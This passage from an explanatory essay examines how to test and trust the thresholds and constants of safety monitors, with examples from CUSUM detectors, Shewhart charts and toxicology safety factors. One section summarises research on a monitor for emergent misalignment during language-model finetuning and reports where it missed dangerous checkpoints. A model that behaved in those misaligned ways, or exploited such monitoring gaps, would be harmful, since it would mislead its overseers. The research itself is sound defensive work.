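The effect of each change also depends on the other. Extra noise shortens the time between false alarms by 709 readings when the baseline is right, but by only 113 when the baseline is already 0.2 too high. Subtracting the two separate losses from the original 938 readings would give an impossible −511. Adding the separate effects also underestimates the increase in false alarms. Separately, the changes add 3.3 and 4.0 false alarms per 1,000 readings, but together they add 10.6.

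### Three ways to vary the inputs

The simplest method changes one input at a time. The tester runs the monitor at its normal settings, changes one input, records the difference, and puts the input back before changing the next:

effect of input i = result with only input i changed − result at the normal settings

One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis changes each of the monitor's constants separately while holding the others at their starting values. It takes one run for each constant, plus one for the starting point. Because it never changes two constants together, it can't detect interactions between them.

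Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, repeats this procedure from many randomly chosen starting points. At each one it calculates an "elementary effect":

elementary effect = (result after increasing input i by a step − result before) / step

The tester changes each input by a fraction of its range, then looks at the average size of the input's effects and how much they vary. In the CUSUM example, with each input changed by its whole range, the two effects of extra noise on the run length are −709 and −113, an average size of 411. The effects of the baseline error are −740 and −144, an average size of 442. The two inputs matter about equally, and the large variation within each pair suggests that each input's effect depends on something else.

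Morris screening can show that an input's effect varies, but not whether this is because the input interacts with another input or because the output responds nonlinearly to the input itself. With few starting points, the screening can also miss a small region where the monitor fails badly.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the results. The tester gives each input a range and a probability distribution, and varies all of them together. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order index is

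Sᵢ = variance of (average Y for each value of Xᵢ) / variance of Y

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester could fix that input. The total index also includes every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = 1 − variance of (average Y for each setting of all the other inputs) / variance of Y

If the four rows of the CUSUM table are equally likely, noise alone accounts for 37% of the variance in run length, the baseline error alone for 43%, and their interaction for the remaining 20%. The total indices are 57% for noise and 63% for the baseline error. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

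These percentages depend on how the tester expresses the result. If the tester analyses the logarithm of the run length, the interaction's share falls from 20% to 3%, because each of the two changes multiplies the run length by a nearly fixed factor. Variance also doesn't reflect how much a change matters in practice. A rise from 5,000 to 6,000 readings between false alarms counts for more than a fall from 938 to 86, although only the fall would be a problem.

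A common way to estimate Sobol indices uses N × (d + 2) runs for d inputs, with N often around 1,000. Testing k, h, noise and baseline together would take about 6,000 runs, compared with 50 for Morris screening from ten starting points and five for one-at-a-time changes. A computer can evaluate Siegmund's formula 6,000 times almost instantly, but for monitors on real robots or patients, each run may require dozens or hundreds of trials. The defibrillator trial could compare only three combinations of settings.

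### The case against changing one thing at a time

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric argument against one-at-a-time designs in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Each combination of inputs can be represented as a point in a cube, with the normal settings at the centre. Changing one input moves the point straight towards a face, so every tested point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle covering 79% of a square. With three, it fills 52% of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional equivalent, and the tested points all lie on ten lines through its centre.

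One-at-a-time tests never reach the corners of the input space, where several inputs are far from normal at once. This weakness is more important than the small percentage of the space they cover, because a few hundred points scattered at random through ten dimensions would also leave nearly all of it untouched. The CUSUM monitor's worst result is in such a corner, even though the monitor has only two inputs.

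Many researchers use these designs anyway. Saltelli reported in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) that 96 out of 100 analyses published in 2014 were flawed. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from a range of disciplines and found that many failed to explore combinations of inputs properly. They consider the problem at least as serious as the misuse of significance tests in statistics.

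These reviews classified the designs of the analyses, and a poor design can still lead to a correct conclusion, so "false" is too strong a word for their findings. Saltelli and colleagues accept changing one input at a time when the model is known to be linear, because a linear model has no interactions to miss. But safety monitors are rarely linear, since they contain thresholds, resets and ceilings, and Siegmund's formula contains an exponential.

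Saltelli and colleagues also discuss why modellers like changing one input at a time. It makes the cause of any difference obvious. Changing several inputs at once is more likely to crash the model, and testing all the uncertainty may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. But they point out that a crash during testing is useful, because it reveals an error the modeller can fix. A result that doesn't change can also reveal an error. In Modgil's first replay of the frustration monitor, the elapsed time was always zero, so trying a few different half-lives would have changed nothing and exposed the bug.

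### A monitor whose errors came in clusters

Three studies from 2026 varied the thresholds of monitors for machine-learning systems. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM to watch for growing unfairness in models that predict illness. Each reading used 1,200 simulated patients to measure the gap in error rates between those with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Partway through each run, the researchers made the model miss more sick patients in the second group.

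They simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, where each seed generated a different population, or cohort. They set h to a multiple of the noise in the run's first eight readings and tried three multiples:

| h, as a multiple of the noise | Faults detected, out of 48 | False alarms | Average readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 11 | 52 |

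The usual trade-off between false alarms and misses appears in the totals, but it hardly existed in any single cohort. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. The third seed had no false alarms and one miss.

Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one cohort fails to transfer to another. The clusters support this, but they set each threshold from the run's own baseline and didn't directly test one cohort's threshold on the others. They also used just three seeds, so the evidence that cohorts matter more than diseases is only suggestive.

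They attribute the misses partly to the second seed's noisier baseline, which raised its threshold. The higher threshold can't be the whole explanation, because seven runs with this seed missed the fault at every setting, including the lowest, where their threshold averaged about 0.22. The seed with no false alarms still detected 15 of 16 faults at the middle setting, where its threshold was higher, at 0.29. The fault was probably harder to detect in the cohort that missed it, whatever the threshold.

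The baseline is another likely cause. The allowance k was 0.005, about a tenth of the noise. An average of eight independent readings is typically off by about a third of the noise (1/√8, or 0.35), more than three times the allowance. If the baseline is too low by that much, the sum tends to climb when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the monitor reacts more slowly. The researchers varied h but not k or the number of baseline readings, so their sweep doesn't show how much either contributed.

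### A threshold with limits on both sides

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied a CUSUM monitor that watches the errors of a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to alert people when the data change. The classifier keeps learning, so its error rate jumps after a change and then falls as it adapts.

Each error adds 1 to the sum, and each prediction subtracts the normal error rate plus an allowance of 0.01. If a change raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, the sum grows by about 0.24 per prediction and would reach a threshold of 25 after roughly 100 predictions. But a classifier that adapts quickly may stop making the extra errors before the sum reaches the threshold.

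Larger changes can be harder to detect. The sum peaked at about 33, on average, for jumps of 19 to 25 percentage points, but at only 19 for a jump of 50 points. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected none of the jumps below 11 points, 92% of those near 33 points, and 4% of the 50-point jumps. With a threshold of 50, it detected almost nothing. With a threshold of 8, it detected most changes, but a threshold that low would cause too many false alarms if the classifier also made errors in normal operation.

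A usable threshold must be high enough to limit false alarms and low enough for the sum to reach it before the classifier adapts. For jumps between 20 and 40 points, Minato and colleagues found that the highest threshold that caught 95% of changes of every size was about 21.9, which also met their limit on false alarms. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold met both requirements. When they raised the top of the range from 40 to 50 points, they found no usable threshold in 63% of resampled datasets.

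Varying only the threshold would have missed this problem. Someone who tested only jumps of 33 points would have approved a threshold of 25, and would probably have expected larger jumps to be easier to detect. The researchers point out that SEA, an established test dataset, contains no jump larger than 21 points, so tests on it would not have revealed the problem either. The limits they report come from sudden changes in simulated data and may not apply to gradual changes.

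### Choosing 6% over 5%

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that inspects checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The monitor uses changes in the model's internal activity to predict what percentage of the model's answers would be misaligned, and raises an alarm if the prediction is above a threshold.

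The sensitivity analysis covered 13 thresholds between 1% and 20% on 624 checkpoints. The combined score in the table rewards catching dangerous checkpoints and, more heavily, avoiding false alarms.

| Threshold | Dangerous checkpoints | Missed | False-alarm rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 227 | 18.9% | 7.8% | 84.6 |
| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% | 93.6 |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 93.4 |
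| 7% | 153 | 9.2% | 2.8% | 91.3 |
| 8% | 135 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 87.3 |

A 5% threshold had the best summary score, but Nghiem and colleagues chose 6% because its score was only 0.2 points lower and its miss rate was about half as high. That choice is sensible for a safety monitor. But the miss rates are hard to compare, because the threshold also defines which checkpoints are dangerous. Moving it from 5% to 6% reclassified 21 checkpoints as safe. The number of misses fell from about 30 to 14, and some of that drop may be due only to the change in definition.

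The difference between 5% and 6% is also too small for the researchers to measure reliably with this test. They asked each checkpoint 72 questions. If all the answers count, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers has a rate of 5.6%, which is dangerous under a 5% threshold and safe under a 6% one. A fifth misaligned answer would raise the rate to 6.9%, which is dangerous under both. A checkpoint with a true rate of 6% would typically produce two to six misaligned answers by chance, so the labels of many borderline checkpoints would change if the researchers repeated the test.

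With the threshold at 6%, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints from three new sets of training data, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. It did worse when the training method changed. It had been calibrated on a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead. On a larger model, Qwen 14B, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting the prediction formula to the larger model's data, with the threshold still at 6%, cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The failure to transfer was mostly in the score, which varying the threshold does not change.

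### What a sweep can't test

A flat result applies only to the range and conditions tested. The combined score of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor varied by only 2.3 points between thresholds of 5% and 7%, so the exact value within that range mattered little for the models in the sweep. But the sweep did not show what would happen on Qwen 14B.

Widening the range helps only if the tester knows how far to widen it. Often the range comes from the same data as the constant and has the same gaps. If an oximeter maker calibrated a device only on light-skinned volunteers, varying the curve across all the differences between those volunteers would not show how the device performs on darker skin. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that modellers may adjust the assumed uncertainty until the results fall in a convenient range.

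Sensitivity analysis also assumes that the formula is correct. Siegmund's approximation assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last, but in many real systems high readings tend to follow one another. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.25, a rough calculation puts the time between false alarms at 100 to 200 readings instead of 938. Varying k, h, noise and baseline wouldn't reveal this, because correlation isn't one of the formula's inputs. Similarly, Modgil's sweep over the time between actions could show that the frustration alarm depended on pace, but trying more half-lives would not have made the decay depend on the number of actions instead of elapsed time.

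A sweep can provide evidence against a formula when no value of a constant works, as Minato and colleagues found for small jumps. The designer then needs a different formula, which the sweep doesn't supply.

### A test that includes the environment

A more useful procedure starts from the decision that the test should inform:

1. Decide in advance which results would be unacceptable.
2. List the conditions that could change along with the constants, and take their ranges from other sites, equipment or populations as well as the calibration data.
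3. Vary the conditions and constants together. If there are many, use Morris screening to find the few that matter.
4. Find the values at which the decision flips from acceptable to unacceptable.
5. Test the monitor on whole environments that played no part in choosing the constants.

Suppose the CUSUM monitor must average at least 500 readings between false alarms. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, Siegmund's formula gives an average of 938. The average falls below 500 if noise rises by 8% or the baseline is off by about 0.08. Smaller changes can also break the requirement when they occur together. The average is 661 with 4% more noise and 671 with a baseline error of 0.04, but 488 with both.

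The designer can use these flip points to decide how much data to collect and to compare values of a constant. The average of n independent readings has a typical error of 1/√n times the noise, so keeping the baseline error below 0.08 times the noise with about 95% confidence takes around 600 normal readings. Raising h from 5 to 6 moves the flip point for noise from 8% to about 19% and adds two readings of delay. The designer can then ask whether the noise at the new site could plausibly be 19% greater, which is easier to answer than whether 6 is the right value for h.

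The last step depends on what counts as a new environment. Nghiem and colleagues chose their threshold by leaving out one random seed at a time, fitting the monitor to the others and testing it on the one left out. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on dangerous and safe checkpoints) was 94.7% in this test, but it fell to 71.7% when they left out a whole training dataset instead. When they left out the harmful medical advice dataset, the monitor missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints on one model and all of them on two others.

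The new environment doesn't always have to resemble the old one closely. In a later test, the researchers left all three sets of harmful advice out of the calibration data but added a set that encourages reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints trained on harmful advice. Without the sports data, it missed 68%, and on three of the four models it missed every one. Those three models had at most three dangerous checkpoints left in their calibration data, so the monitor had almost no examples of the failure it was meant to detect.

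## When is it reasonable to trust a constant that no theory explains?

Tests at new sites are the best evidence about a constant, but designers often have to choose one before such tests are possible. They may know only that it has worked somewhere else. A sceptic could argue that this is worth very little:

1. The constant worked in one environment.
2. Its success depended on features of that environment.
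3. Without a theory, nobody knows which features.
4. A new environment may lack some of them.
5. So past success gives little reason to trust the constant there.

Each premise is true of some constants but nearly false of others. If a designer can show that a premise fails for a particular constant, they have a reason to trust that constant.

### Shewhart's defence from practice

Even the claim that a constant worked can be doubtful. Investigators reported no trial of Uber's one-second braking delay, so there was no known success to extrapolate from.

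*Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) offers better evidence for a constant used in inspecting telephone equipment. An inspector measures small samples, plots the average of each on a chart, and marks limits three standard deviations above and below the expected value. (This is the standard deviation of the sample averages, not of single items.) If a point falls outside the limits, engineers look for a cause.

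Mathematics alone can't supply the three in Shewhart's three-sigma limits, because the best limits depend on what a needless search costs compared with a missed fault. Shewhart wrote that only evidence that a criterion works can justify it, not "a fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems". Experience suggested that three was acceptable, and he used it for practically every kind of product, though he conceded that the best value might differ between them.

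The evidence included about thirty telephone items that factories made by the million. As engineers traced and removed the causes of points outside the limits, the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. Shewhart admitted that this evidence was one-sided, because it showed that points outside the limits had causes worth finding, but not that points inside had none. A study of electrical insulation gave some evidence about the points inside. After engineers found and removed the causes of several averages outside the limits, all the later averages fell inside, and engineers found nothing more to remove despite considerable further work.

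This is reasonable support for limits near three, but Shewhart doesn't compare three with 2.5 or 3.5. If the averages follow a bell curve, moving the limits from 3 to 2.5 makes false alarms 4.6 times as common, which could matter to a factory where searches are expensive. Wheeler and Neave (2015), in *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, still hold that success in practice is the ultimate justification for the method, and that probability models explain why it succeeds.

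Theory also limits how much the rule depends on its environment. Chebyshev's theorem, which Shewhart cites, shows that at most one reading in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. The actual rate is 0.27% for a bell curve, zero if readings spread evenly over a range, and 1.8% for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Averaging four readings at a time reduces the exponential rate only to 1.0%.

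Shewhart tried the chart on 25 samples of four from each of three artificial distributions and got no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate for each distribution could still be as high as 12%, so the trial was far too small to detect differences between them. The amount of data used to set the limits matters more than the distribution. Shewhart estimated that limits based on two samples of four would give perhaps five false alarms in 100 trials, instead of three in 1,000.

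### How varied a track record must be

To judge whether a constant will work in a new environment, a designer should count the environments where it has been tested, not the readings, because even a million readings from one factory are evidence about only that factory. If the constant has worked in ten environments chosen at random from all those where people might use it, the designer can be 95% confident only that it would fail in less than 26% of the environments in that whole group. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 environments without a failure, just as a 5% limit on false alarms took 59 safe runs.

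Few constants have a record like that, and the sites where a constant is tried aren't a random sample. Designers tend to try a monitor first where they expect it to work, and users who give up on it may never report why. Shewhart's thirty items were varied products, but they all came from the telephone industry.

A designer can make up for having few test sites by deliberately choosing ones that differ. If the designer suspects that noise matters, one very quiet site and one very noisy site are more informative than twenty average ones. This assumes that the monitor gets steadily better or worse as noise increases, and it doesn't help with features that nobody suspects of mattering.

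### Carrying a result to a new population

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem called the extrapolator's circle. To know that two places are alike in every way that matters, we might have to know so much about the new place that we no longer need the result from the old one. Steel proposes comparing only the steps of a causal process where the two are likely to differ. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright stresses that a cause usually needs supporting conditions to have its effect, so evidence that something worked in the old place must come with evidence that those conditions exist in the new one. For instance, a defibrillator threshold of 200 bpm works only if the device tolerates enough missed beats.

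Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give mathematical conditions for carrying the result of an experiment to a new population. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles for that group × group's share of New York)

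Suppose the trial tests a longer alarm delay, which harms 1% of younger patients and 6% of older ones (these numbers are invented). If 80% of the Los Angeles patients are younger, the delay harms 2% of patients there. If only half of New York's patients are younger, it will harm 3.5% there.

The formula can fail if the trial recorded a stand-in for age. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as their example, but a hospital's phone app is simpler. Suppose 90% of younger patients and 10% of older patients use the app, which has no effect on the harm. In Los Angeles, 74% of patients then use it, and the delay harms 1.1% of users and 4.5% of non-users. In New York, only 50% use it. Weighting the Los Angeles harm rates by New York's app use predicts that the delay will harm 2.8% of New York's patients.

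That prediction is wrong whether or not New York's patients are older. If the two cities' patients have the same ages and the app is less popular in New York, the true figure is 2.0%. If New York's patients are older and people of each age use the app equally often in both cities, it is 3.5%. Both explanations fit the observed 50%, so the researchers can't tell from data on app use whether the prediction is too high or too low unless they know why the cities differ.

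Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a "selection diagram". Arrows show what causes what, and extra marks show which causal mechanisms might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mark off means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, we can't use the experiment in the old population to draw conclusions about the new one.

This partly answers the sceptic. A designer can trust a constant without a full theory of why it works if there is good reason to think that the place where it was tested and the place where it will be used differ only in measurable ways. The designer also needs results for every group that matters in the new place. An oximeter maker that tested only light-skinned volunteers can't reweight its results to represent patients with darker skin.

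### When people adapt to the alarm

A new policy can change the behaviour that a constant depends on. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976. Past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but this pattern depended on what people expected. If a government accepts more inflation to keep unemployment down, as some economists inferred it could, workers and firms come to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds.

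The Lucas critique applies to a monitor when its alarms change what operators do. Suppose a plant has 100 faults a year. Its monitor catches 70 of them and raises 1,000 alarms in total. Operators check 90% of alarms, so they deal with 63 faults. Old recordings show that a lower threshold would catch 85 faults but raise 4,000 alarms. If operators still checked 90%, they would deal with about 77 faults. But if they checked only 60% because there were so many alarms, they would deal with 51, and the lower threshold would make the plant less safe.

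People can also respond to better protection by taking more risks. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) cites research in which drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Similarly, a monitor that reliably catches mistakes may lead its operators to check their own work less.

The critique has little force where nothing adapts to the constant. A pump or a heart doesn't behave differently because someone has changed a monitor's threshold. Where people do adapt, replaying old recordings is weak evidence for a new constant, because the recordings show how operators behaved under the old one. A trial of the new constant in real use includes their reaction, if it lasts long enough for their habits to change.

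### Seconds, ratios and doses

Dimensional analysis can reveal some of what a constant depends on. A relation between physical quantities can't depend on whether we measure in seconds or minutes, so we can always rewrite it using pure numbers, such as one time divided by another. If a rule contains a constant in seconds, some other time in the environment must determine whether that constant is long or short.

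For the pump whose starting surge sets off an alarm, the other time is the length of the surge. Suppose surges last τ seconds on average, and a surge in progress always has the same chance of ending in the next moment. The share that outlast a delay of d seconds is then e^(−d/τ). With a five-second delay, 8% of surges still cause an alarm if they average two seconds, and 37% do if they average five. Setting the delay to 2.5 times the average surge gives 8% in both cases. The network timer's multiplier is also a ratio of this kind, so it kept working better after the move to data centres than the 200 ms floor did.

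A ratio can still fail if the pattern of surges changes. If 80% of surges last one second and 20% last six, the average is still two seconds, but the six-second ones outlast the five-second delay.

The right delay may also depend on how long a real fault takes to cause a disaster. If the average surge lasts 20 seconds, the ratio gives a delay of 50 seconds, which is too long if a fault bursts the pipe after 30. The delay must be long compared with a surge and short compared with the time to disaster, and for some pumps no delay meets both conditions.

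Or the ratio may use the wrong quantity. Toxicologists usually express doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which sounds like a fair way to compare a rat with a person. But as Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, explain, many bodily functions increase more slowly than weight, roughly in proportion to weight raised to the power 0.75. The equivalent human dose per kilogram is therefore lower than the rat's by a factor of

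(human weight / rat weight)^0.25

The fourth root of the ratio of body weights is about 4 for a 70 kg person and a 0.25 kg rat, and about 7 for the same person and a 30-gram mouse. Experts had considered doses per unit of body surface, which fit better, but kept body weight because it was familiar and convenient. Some chemicals don't follow either rule. The lethal dose of one dioxin differs between hamsters and guinea pigs by a factor of up to 10,000.

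### The hundredfold safety factor

The best-known constant in toxicology began as a convention and was partly justified later. In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed dividing the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. For example, if that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram a day in rats, the safe dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

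An international committee adopted the factor later in the 1950s and called it arbitrary. It was meant to cover differences between species, the much larger number of people exposed, the variety of human illnesses, errors in estimating what people eat, and the possibility that additives reinforce one another.

By the early 1980s, toxicologists had reinterpreted the safety factor of 100 as 10 for differences between animals and people multiplied by 10 for differences among people. They no longer cited interactions between chemicals as a reason for the factor, but they kept it at 100.

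In 1993 Renwick divided each 10 again, into a part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a part for how strongly the tissues react to it. An international programme adopted a modified version the next year:

| | Absorbing and removing the chemical | Reaction of the tissues | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Differences among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

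Renwick had some data, mostly on medicines, but chose parts whose product was 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". The limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for the top-left cell alone.

The division was still useful because it let toxicologists correct the constant one part at a time. If measurements for a chemical show that people need a factor of 2 in the top-left cell, the total falls from 100 to 50, and if they need 8, it rises to 200.

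Later data show that 10 is not a worst case for either row. For 37% of the 61 cancer drugs in one comparison, the dose that killed a tenth of mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. For dogs the figure was 3%. These figures are rough because they compare deaths in animals with side effects in very sick people. Exceeding one factor of 10 also doesn't use up the full factor of 100. If the average person is 15 times as sensitive as the test animal, the remaining margin still covers anyone up to 6.7 times as sensitive as the average person.

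*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that uncertainty factors are not arbitrary, because we should seek only as much precision as a subject allows. That is a good reason to use a round number, but it doesn't show that the number should be 100 rather than 50 or 300.

*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) keeps the factor of 100 for the European Food Safety Authority but recommends that an international group re-examine its basis. It notes that any change would need international agreement because regulators use the factor worldwide. That need for agreement could be enough to have kept the factor in use, so its long survival is weak evidence that it is right.

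The same guidance shows how data can seem to confirm a constant when they reflect the design of the experiments. When every dose in an animal study does harm, toxicologists have often divided the lowest one by 3 to estimate a harmless dose. In 90-day studies whose doses were at most four-fold apart, the lowest harmful dose was on average 2.6 to 2.8 times the highest harmless one, which is close to 3. But this ratio depends on which doses the experimenters chose. If they test 10, 30 and 90 milligrams and harm first appears at 30, the ratio is 3. When Bennekou and colleagues included studies with wider gaps between doses, the average rose to between 4.2 and 5.4. They now prefer to avoid the calculation, but where it is necessary they recommend dividing by the spacing of doses in the study itself.

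### Safety factors or probabilities

Engineers have long argued over whether to replace safety factors with calculated probabilities of failure. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for replacing safety factors because strength and load both vary, so a single ratio between them doesn't show how likely the structure is to fail.

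The same safety factor can give very different failure rates. Suppose the factor is 2, so strength is on average twice the load, and both follow bell curves. If each has a standard deviation of 10% of its own average, the load exceeds the strength about once in 260,000 cases. If the standard deviations are 20%, it does so about once in 79.

But the calculated probability depends on rare extremes, about which there is little data. For example, a load might have a standard deviation of one third of its average. The gamma and lognormal curves, both standard for such quantities, each give it a 7.9% chance of exceeding 1.5 times its average. For three times the average, the gamma curve gives about 1 in 54,000 and the lognormal about 1 in 5,100. The choice of curve changes this second probability about tenfold, yet ordinary measurements would hardly distinguish the two curves.

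Hansson adds that safety factors protect against imperfect theories, unknown kinds of failure and human error, which are hard to express as probabilities. The safety calculation itself may contain an error. Suppose it puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Nobody can measure that 1%, so a better calculation of the original risk would not remove the problem. Hansson therefore argues that a ship should carry lifeboats even if an analysis finds it practically unsinkable.

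Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers to which engineers can't assign a meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat such rules as methods for making decisions, not as standards of what is right. On that view, an engineer can reasonably use a factor of 2 when a decision can't wait, without believing that 2 is the correct number.

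The sceptical argument therefore also applies to derived constants. For example, a false-alarm guarantee for a robot monitor can fail when the robot gets a new task. The advantage of a derived constant is that it comes with stated assumptions, which a user at a new site can check. If nobody checks them, a well-tested constant with no theory behind it may be the safer choice.

Safety factors are also harder to apply to monitors than to bridges. Making a bridge stronger costs money but rarely makes it more dangerous, whereas guarding a monitor against one kind of error usually makes another kind more likely.
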